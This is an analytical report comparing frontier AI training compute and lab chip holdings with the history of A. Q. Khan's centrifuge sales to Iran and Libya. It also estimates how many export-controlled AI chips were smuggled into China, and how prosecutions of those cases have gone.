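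The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Completing that many H100-hours in 90 days would take about 114,000 H100s.

The two estimates for Grok 4 are consistent only if each chip averaged 57% of its peak 16-bit speed, which is high. At 40% utilisation, the run would have needed 163,000 H100s. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Both estimates rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

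| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Chips the developer used | H100s needed at 40% utilisation over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | about 10^27 (speculative) | unknown | 325,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 114,000 H100s, if the run took 90 days | 163,000 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 6.6 × 10^25 | unknown | 21,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 2,000 H800s | 1,100 |
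| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 16,000 H100s | 12,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | about 25,000 A100s | 6,500 |

The older counts vary in reliability. Meta and DeepSeek published theirs, but OpenAI has never confirmed the 25,000 A100s widely reported for GPT-4, which are equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest known training runs of its time, used twice that many H100s.

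DeepSeek-V3 is the case people cite most often to argue that frontier AI does not need many chips. The model matched or beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests with about a sixth of the training FLOP, and DeepSeek trained it in under two months on about 2,000 chips. But that count covers only the final run. DeepSeek said its published training cost left out earlier research and experiments, so the chip count does not show that a company with 2,000 chips could have developed the model.

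Estimates for the most secretive developers can also be circular. When a developer publishes enough about a model's design and training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by their running time and an assumed utilisation. When even that information is missing, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred a language model's training FLOP from its benchmark scores. Such an estimate cannot show how much computing a given level of performance requires, because it is based on an assumption about that relationship.

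### The biggest run and the best model

The best model does not always come from the biggest run. For years, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much computing as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, OpenAI used about a fifteenth of that, so the final run needed about 21,000 H100s for three months rather than 325,000.

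GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in method. Developers had been using about a hundred times as much computing for pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for post-training, the later phase that makes it useful. From around September 2024, new post-training techniques taught models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, though the estimate is based on limited data and the reduction varies by benchmark.

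OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the chips for experiments and the training data to do so while competitors were catching up. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI was badly disappointed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much training computing as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's count. Three times GPT-4's total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which 20,000 H100s can perform in about 90 days. For most of that period, a developer with tens of thousands of H100s had enough chips for the final training run of a leading model, if it also had the expertise. Some developers did much bigger runs without getting clearly better models. If the guess for Claude Mythos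 is right, the best models have since come from much bigger runs again.

### What the rest of the chips do

Before a final training run, a laboratory runs experiments at various sizes to find out which ideas work. It also uses existing models to write training data, called synthetic data, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' spending on computing for research and development (R&D) went to the final training runs of released models.

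| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their total spending comes from the documents they filed. The shares of spending that went to final runs are less certain, because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each run. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

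The same figures roughly indicate how many chips a smaller developer uses. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, MiniMax could have rented 5,000 to 11,000 H800s for a year with its budget, and Z.ai 8,000 to 16,000. These counts cover experiments as well as final runs, although Z.ai's excludes hardware it owned. Both companies were training and releasing large models, though not the best in the world, with thousands of chips rather than hundreds of thousands.

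A company behind the frontier might also be able to skip many of the experiments. It can read published research, study how rivals' models behave, or train its own model on their output, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. If followers save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets than at the frontier. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. Without its video models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to about 12%, close to the shares of the other two companies. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

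Reinforcement learning has added to the demand for chips. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Generating the attempts uses a chip's arithmetic less efficiently than pre-training does. At 10% utilisation, it takes four times as many chips to do the same number of operations in the same time as at 40%. Besides the final run, developers need many trial runs to get the method right, and those trials take more computation with larger models.

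Serving users takes most of what remains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, when it had around a billion users. In 2024, a larger share went to R&D. Anthropic, with fewer users, used most of its computing in 2025 for research and training.

Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If R&D used that half, and final training runs still took a tenth of R&D spending, as in 2024, those runs would have used an average of about 90,000 H100-equivalents over a year at that capacity. This is a rough guide, because a laboratory can put many more chips on a run for a few months and none at other times.

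### How many chips the leading laboratories use

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover the chips each laboratory used for research, training and inference, whether or not it owned them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
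| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the first four. The company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales of each chip model. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a very close result, 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two methods gave results that were further apart, 384,000 and 506,000.

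The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because the estimate relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. In it, OpenAI put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that its chips may be cheaper. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's computing goes to the laboratory. Epoch AI describes its own estimate of Meta's split as "pretty rough".

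These numbers are almost a year old, and they were growing quickly. OpenAI's capacity rose about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. At August 2025 prices for long-term rentals, that would rent about three million H100-equivalents. Prices may have changed, and some of the money goes to things other than chips, so this estimate shows only the likely scale.

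Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and these five laboratories together probably had less than half.

### The largest sites

A leading laboratory usually has its chips in several data centres. Because distance makes a shared run less efficient, the largest single site is a guide to the largest run a developer could do in one place. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track the record capacity of a single site, which rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months.

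| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | about 1,500,000 |

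The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026. Colossus 2 has gone well past the 1.1 million that Epoch AI had projected for July, and the record is still doubling about every seven months. Other projects have been slower. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus to reach a million by October but lists it at 770,000 in its latest ranking, behind Oracle's data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, which has just over a million, and New Carlisle, which has 818,000. The largest project on Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, which it expects to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

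If all of Colossus 2 could work on a single run at 40% utilisation, it would complete 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days and repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in less than a day. A site's total is an upper limit on the chips available for one run, because Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not the owner has networked them together, and because several companies may share the chips. Colossus 2's users include Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

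The number of chips at a site can also be a poor measure of its computing capacity. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI counts as 470,000 H100-equivalents. A site with the same capacity in GB200s would have about 186,000 chips, just over a quarter as many.

The largest sites that Epoch AI has identified in China are much smaller. A Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That would have matched the world's largest site in September 2024. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. China may have larger sites, since Epoch AI's database covered less than half of the world's AI computing in September 2026.

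### Why the count falls for a fixed result and rises at the frontier

Newer chips reduce the number a developer needs for a given run. Replacing H100s with GB200s, for example, cuts it by 60%. Epoch AI calculates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Better algorithms have in some cases had an even larger effect. The reasoning techniques of 2024 reduced the pre-training needed roughly tenfold.

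These gains quickly reduce the number of chips needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Training GPT-4 took 25,000 A100s. The same number of operations would take about 6,500 H100s for 90 days, or about 2,600 GB200s. DeepSeek later produced a model at least as good with 2,000 H800s, using fewer operations.

A model built for one purpose can also need fewer chips to train than a general one. Meta says it trains the systems that choose its users' posts and advertisements on "thousands" of accelerators, and these systems support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. But running a narrow model can still take many chips. Meta's recommendation systems serve billions of people, and industry analysts estimated in mid-2025 that they used 50 to 60% of the company's accelerators. A state that wanted a narrow model for a small number of military or intelligence users would not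 need most of that capacity.

Frontier developers use these savings for larger models and more training, because their rivals do the same. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, so developers have been increasing their spending much faster than chips have been getting cheaper. With computing growing fivefold a year, the gain from moving from H100s to GB200s offsets about seven months of growth, and a tenfold saving from better algorithms offsets less than a year and a half.

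GPT-5 looks like an exception because its final run was smaller, but OpenAI did not reduce its total use of chips. Its spending on computing for R&D rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to an estimated $8 to 9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also argued at the time that final runs could not stay smaller for long. By one estimate, developers were increasing the computing for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. This computing started as a small part of the total, but at that pace it would soon be so large that increasing it further would require much larger runs. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next major model to use more computing than GPT-4.5, although it warned that shortages of good training data and of suitable tasks for reinforcement learning might hinder this.

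If the computing used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer that has just enough chips to match one year's largest run in three months will need 15 months to match the next year's with the same chips.

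## How many centrifuges secret suppliers delivered

The best-documented black-market supplier of centrifuges is the network that the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran until 2003. Investigators can account for only about 520 whole machines that it sold abroad, roughly 500 to Iran and 22 to Libya. Even working well, that many early centrifuges would take about five years to make one significant quantity from natural uranium. But Khan also sold drawings and sample parts, and by 2013 Iran had installed more than 15,000 centrifuges, almost all of them built domestically.

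### What Iran and North Korea bought

Iran turned to the black market in the mid-1980s, after failing to buy enrichment technology openly. The IAEA (2006) describes a handwritten page recording an offer that a foreign intermediary reportedly made to Iran in 1987. The offer covered a dismantled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), Iran said it received only some parts of two dismantled centrifuges, along with drawings and specifications. The agency found this account consistent with its other evidence.

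Larger deliveries followed between 1994 and 1996. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, count 500 P-1 centrifuges, the Pakistani model that Iran copied as the IR-1. Pakistan had retired some of them, and the network may have had others made. The IAEA refers mainly to components, so many of the 500 may have arrived as parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the 500 centrifuges could have made about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. At the output Iran later got from its own IR-1s, they would have made about 7% of a significant quantity a year.

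Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Dubai businessman who handled much of the network's trade, told the Malaysian police that Iran paid about $3 million in cash for two containers of used centrifuges (Malaysia's Inspector General of Police, 2004). If those containers held all 500 machines, Iran paid about $6,000 for each. The parts were poor, so in 1996 the network compensated Iran with a full set of drawings for the P-2, Pakistan's more powerful second model.

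No reliable count has emerged of the centrifuges supplied to North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein concluded in 2005 that the country had received centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of possible suppliers. Khan confessed to selling to North Korea, which denied having a centrifuge programme. In 2010 North Korea showed American scientists a plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

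| Buyer | Date | Whole machines | Parts | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | None | Some parts of two P-1s | P-1 drawings |
| Iran | 1994–96 | About 500 P-1s, perhaps in pieces | Included in the 500 | P-2 drawings |
| Libya | 1991 | None | Some P-1 parts | Some P-1 documents |
| Libya | 1997 | 20 P-1s | Most parts for 200 more | |
| Libya | 2000 | 2 P-2s | | |
| Libya | 2002–04 | None of the 10,000 P-2s ordered | Many P-2 parts, none of them rotating | Full P-1 and P-2 drawings (delivery date unclear) |
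| North Korea | 1990s to early 2000s | "A few" | Unknown | Centrifuge designs |

### Libya's order for 10,000 machines

Libya's purchases are better documented because it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and let inspectors in. Much of the history comes from the IAEA's summary of its investigation, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. A senior Libyan official turned the offer down because the country lacked the people and industry to use it.

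Libya reached a deal with Khan by 1991 and received some documents and parts, which its officials thought were worth less than they had paid. A UN embargo in 1992 stopped the rest, leaving much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of what Khan's network delivered to Iran between 1994 and 1996.

Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled P-1s and parts for another 200. (Libya called its models the L-1 and L-2, but they were essentially the P-1 and P-2.) The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) reports that the parts came without magnets or rotors (the cylinders that spin), so they were not complete machines, though some accounts treat them as 200 more centrifuges. Libya began installing three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none when it moved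 the equipment in April 2002.

The Khan network delivered two sample P-2 centrifuges to Libya in September 2000. One was unfit for use with uranium gas, according to Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*. Libya ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the number to 10,000, together with the equipment to run them as a plant. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that such a plant could have produced enough enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. The Wisconsin Project assumes that each of Iran's versions of the P-2 produces 5 SWU a year. At that rate, 10,000 machines would produce 50,000 SWU a year, enough for about nine significant quantities, which is consistent with Albright and Hinderstein's estimate.

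Each P-2 has around 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. The network spread the work across companies in 13 countries. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian factory with a permanent staff of about 30, made 15% of the parts. Its managers told police they had thought they were supplying the oil and gas industry.

Libya had 10,000 P-2 centrifuges on order, and parts for them began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. When the programme ended a year later, none of the centrifuges had been delivered complete, and Libya could not have assembled even one because the network had not delivered any of the rotating parts. A company in South Africa had tried to make the rotors and failed. Inspectors found the delivered parts still in unopened boxes.

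### The seizure of the BBC China

In September 2003, American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The ship's owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers in early October. The Malaysian police list of the main items totals 25,442 parts, about 2.5% of the million parts Libya needed.

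US officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. The Malaysian figures are much lower. Scomi supplied the seized parts, and its entire order, sent in four shipments, was worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time). The officials may have been estimating what Libya paid the network, or the police list may leave out some of the cargo.

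The search also missed a container of P-2 parts on the same ship. The container reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya reported it to the IAEA. Tahir told the Malaysian police that a Turkish supplier's goods for Libya had also been on board and had gone through without trouble, as did a shipment of electrical equipment two weeks later.

The seizure mattered mainly because it exposed the programme. Libya was already in secret talks with the United States and Britain, and on December 19, 2003 it announced it would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. American officials disagreed about how much the seizure had influenced the decision. Dawn quotes one who thought a causal link was arguable but hard to establish, while another believed losing the cargo had sped up the talks.

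Libya then informed on its suppliers, and police in several countries arrested members of the network. In September 2004, a raid in South Africa recovered most of an enrichment plant, according to the Mail & Guardian (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that this equipment could run 1,000 centrifuges. But the IAEA says Libyan engineers had studied a complete set of supporting equipment for 10,000 centrifuges in another African country, and this was probably the same equipment.

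Libya was a long way from a working plant and had enriched no uranium. It had asked the network about buying 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, and received about 2 tonnes, which contained less than a quarter of the natural uranium needed for one significant quantity. It also had nearly 1,600 tonnes of uranium in ore concentrate but no equipment to turn it into this gas.

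Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if it had carried on and the network had stayed hidden. That estimate looks optimistic, because someone would have had to solve the rotor problem, and a programme that had not managed to complete a cascade of nine centrifuges would soon have had to run thousands.

### What a few drawings can do

Pakistan's own programme began with centrifuge blueprints stolen from Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium. Khan copied them while working for Urenco in the Netherlands, after India's nuclear test of 1974. According to the Acronym Institute, he left in 1976 with the designs and a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. Khan later said that Pakistan had working prototypes within two years, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports his claim that the plant at Kahuta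 was making weapons-grade uranium by 1982. Pakistan did build the plant, but both dates come from Khan, who carefully promoted his own legend.

The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the blueprints. Albright and Hinderstein judge that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help. In 2006 they wrote that the country's weapons programme still relied on imported spare parts and special materials. The United States cut off economic and military aid in April 1979 to try to stop Pakistan. In *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them*, Perkovich finds no single covert action or policy decision in the public record that would have made Pakistan give up.

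Iran started with even less, just drawings and parts of two machines. It assigned three researchers to the work for the first six years and was still struggling to make reliable P-1s in the late 1990s. Once it could make them, its numbers rose quickly. Iran completed its first cascade of 164 machines in March 2006. By November 2007 it had 18 such cascades, or 2,952 centrifuges, about six times as many as it had bought from Khan.

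The drawings that Iran received as compensation in 1996 turned out to be far more useful than the faulty goods. Iran says it did nothing with them until 2002. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* traces the country's second generation of centrifuges to P-2 drawings and components from Khan, although in 2007 the IAEA found no credible evidence that Iran had bought any P-2 parts in the 1990s. Iran's IR-2m centrifuge descends from the P-2 design. The IR-2m machines that Iran had installed by May 2025 had at least 70 times the capacity of the 500 P-1s, if the P-1s performed as Iran's own copies did.

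A proven design shows a state which arrangements work, so it doesn't have to discover for itself which ones fail, and its engineers can measure their own parts against a sample. But the state must still be able to use the design and the sample. Libya had complete drawings of both models on two computer disks, with instructions for assembly and testing, as well as sample machines and most of the equipment for a workshop to make parts. But nothing suggests that it ever produced a working centrifuge of its own.

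### Whether export controls can stop centrifuges

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

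The argument depends on a first weapon needing only a few thousand poor centrifuges. The tools for making such machines were state of the art in the 1950s, but ordinary industry surpassed them long ago. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp said that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s and that there is now "really no way" to stop countries from making centrifuges good enough for weapons. Kemp would put more effort into addressing the reasons states want the bomb, such as threats from their neighbours and prestige.

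The historical count covers only states that built enrichment facilities, so it is little help in judging those that considered building one and decided against it, as Libya did in 1984. The states that succeeded without foreign help include industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, whose success is weak evidence that poorer countries could do the same. Pakistan, Iran and Libya, the cases that worried Western governments most, all used foreign designs and suppliers.

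Defenders of controls can also point to how long these programmes took. Iran took nineteen years to get from its first drawings to its first full cascade, while Pakistan, if Khan's dates are right, took about six to get from stolen blueprints to weapons-grade uranium. Controls probably explain part of the difference. Because Iran could not buy openly, it depended on a supplier that sold it bad parts. Later, a company working on the P-2 for Iran obtained 150 magnets and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled. But Iran also chose to assign very few people to the project until 1997.

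The evidence for Libya is more direct. The 1992 UN embargo halted a signed deal, and the first centrifuges did not arrive until 1997. But the embargo was a sanction on the whole country rather than a licensing rule for centrifuges, and some of the blocked equipment ended up in Iran.

Iraq's case is harder to interpret. Wood and colleagues recount that its centrifuge programme began in 1987 and made no progress until German engineers helped. By January 1991 it had tested a machine based on an old Urenco design. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Khan had offered it help with both centrifuges and a weapon, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap. They asked for a sample and later told inspectors that they never received one. Iraq's early difficulties are consistent with export controls having worked, but it overcame those difficulties with the engineers' expertise, which is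 harder to intercept than a shipment of parts.

Kemp accepts much of this. By Jenkins's account, Kemp recognises that controls force states to develop the technology themselves, slow them down while they solve problems, and can keep them from building high-performance machines. Kemp also says that weak domestic institutions held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, and that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. The remaining disagreement is about how much a delay matters. Libya's delay lasted long enough for its government to change its mind, but Iran's did not.

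### What a count of deliveries measures

An order on Libya's scale is vulnerable because it needs many suppliers and repeated shipments, and the lack of one kind of part can make all the others useless. A single seizure of even a small share of the goods can also lead investigators to the rest of the supply chain, as one did in 2003.

Know-how is much harder to take back. The IAEA noted in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was stored electronically and so was easy to pass on. Seizing one copy of a drawing doesn't remove the other copies or the knowledge engineers have already gained.

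The number of centrifuges delivered is therefore a poor measure of what a buyer has gained. If someone had intercepted the 500 machines on their way to Iran, Iran would have directly lost less than a tenth of a significant quantity a year, assuming the machines performed like its own IR-1s. The drawings led to far more capacity, but a count of machines would not have included them.

A smuggled AI chip, by contrast, is a finished product, so a buyer who receives half an order can use that half. But owning an H100 gives the buyer no comparable ability to make another. That takes an advanced chip factory, and US export controls also cover the equipment for those. China makes its own accelerators, but it relies on a domestic chip industry that buying Nvidia chips does not provide. The number of smuggled chips is therefore a much better guide to what smuggling has added than the number of smuggled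 centrifuges. Iran needed the P-2 drawings only once, but a developer that relies on smugglers has to keep buying chips to stay near the frontier.

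## How many AI chips have been smuggled

Smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, published in April 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Many of the chips were faster than an H100, so the physical number was lower, about 466,000. Together they provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

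Public allegations account for less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch inferred the rest in two ways, one based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and the other on sellers who offer banned chips inside China. A smuggled chip is normally diverted first and then sold in China, so both methods estimate the same total, and the published figure combines them.

### From known cases to a total

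Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. It leaves out shipments known to have failed. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents. One concerns about 80,000 chips in servers made by the Californian company Super Micro. The other concerns about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents, that seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The largest of the other ten cases involves 10,000 chips, and the smallest involves a student with six A100s.

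Some allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may have ended up outside China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, and it treats the two big cases separately. Prosecutors say that $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to a front company and that most of them reached China, but they specify only $510 million worth that did. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing chips did.

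Epoch AI then guesses what share of smuggling has come to light. Its median is 25%, with a 90% range of 10 to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It based this partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Those crimes may be a better guide than drug smuggling, because catching one offender can expose years of earlier deals.

A rough version of the calculation shows how much the total depends on this guess. Three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the others come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting 20% for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000, and dividing that by the detection rate gives the total.

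| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI ran simulations that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain number. The median result was 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the range in the table. Better evidence about the known cases would therefore narrow the estimate only a little.

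A single detection rate also works poorly when cases differ so much in size. If large schemes are easier to find than small ones, investigators may already have found most of the large ones. Multiplying the Super Micro case by four would then add three schemes of the same size that never existed. But even a large scheme may be hard to find if insiders at a server maker run it. If prosecutors had never uncovered the Super Micro case, the rough calculation above would have produced an estimate less than half as large.

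### Counting the sellers

Journalists have been able to find sellers of export-controlled chips in China because selling the chips there is legal and the sellers want customers. Epoch AI draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, which found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

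The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives 120,000 chips a year. The average is higher because a few very large sellers raise it.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists had reported on that year's smuggling. It also allowed for much bigger sellers between April and July, when the United States was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20, Chinese buyers' main legal source. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in those months, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. A billion dollars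 would have bought about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

Some companies arrange their own smuggling instead of buying from these sellers. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through middlemen and scales up its total to include the rest. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The number of sellers is fairly well supported, but the number of chips each one sells is not. The highest estimate of chips per seller is almost 60 times the lowest, and much of the evidence is what sellers, who have reasons to exaggerate, told reporters. A chip that passes through two brokers could also be counted twice.

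The two estimates overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but ranges this wide would overlap even if one estimate were badly wrong. Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate. This is because both distributions have a long upper tail, and averaging random draws from them raises the median. Averaging also makes the combined range narrower than either original.

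### Earlier estimates

In 2023, forecasters expected smugglers to bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Late that year the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that the volume was still fairly low but expected larger operations to follow. Later estimates put the volume for 2024 above 100,000 chips.

Two of those estimates came before Epoch AI's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, built on their figure to estimate the number for 2025. The table gives the medians, and the total in its first column is the sum of the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures.

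| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, total | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, total | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums of the two years because they are medians of simulated totals.)

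Epoch AI's total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch assumes the smuggled chips were newer models. For 2024, it assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s than CNAS did. Based on the Financial Times's reporting and the Super Micro indictment, it assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the newer B300s.

The shift to newer chips also explains most of the growth in smuggled computing power between the two years. The number of chips rose by about two-thirds, but their computing power tripled. One B200 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s or eight A100s, so a smuggler who switches from A100s to B200s can deliver the same computing power with an eighth as many chips.

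The similarity of the estimates is weak evidence that any of them is right, because ChinaTalk's figure builds on CNAS's and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's method. Only the diversion estimate uses a different approach.

### The prosecutions

The strongest evidence comes from criminal cases, but courts have tested little of it so far.

| Case | Quantity alleged | Legal position in December 2026 |
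|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion in sales to a front company, about 80,000 chips | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Named in the Super Micro indictment but not charged |
| San Gabriel Valley company | More than $300 million, perhaps 10,000 chips | Owner arrested on October 1, 2026 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | Plea deal |

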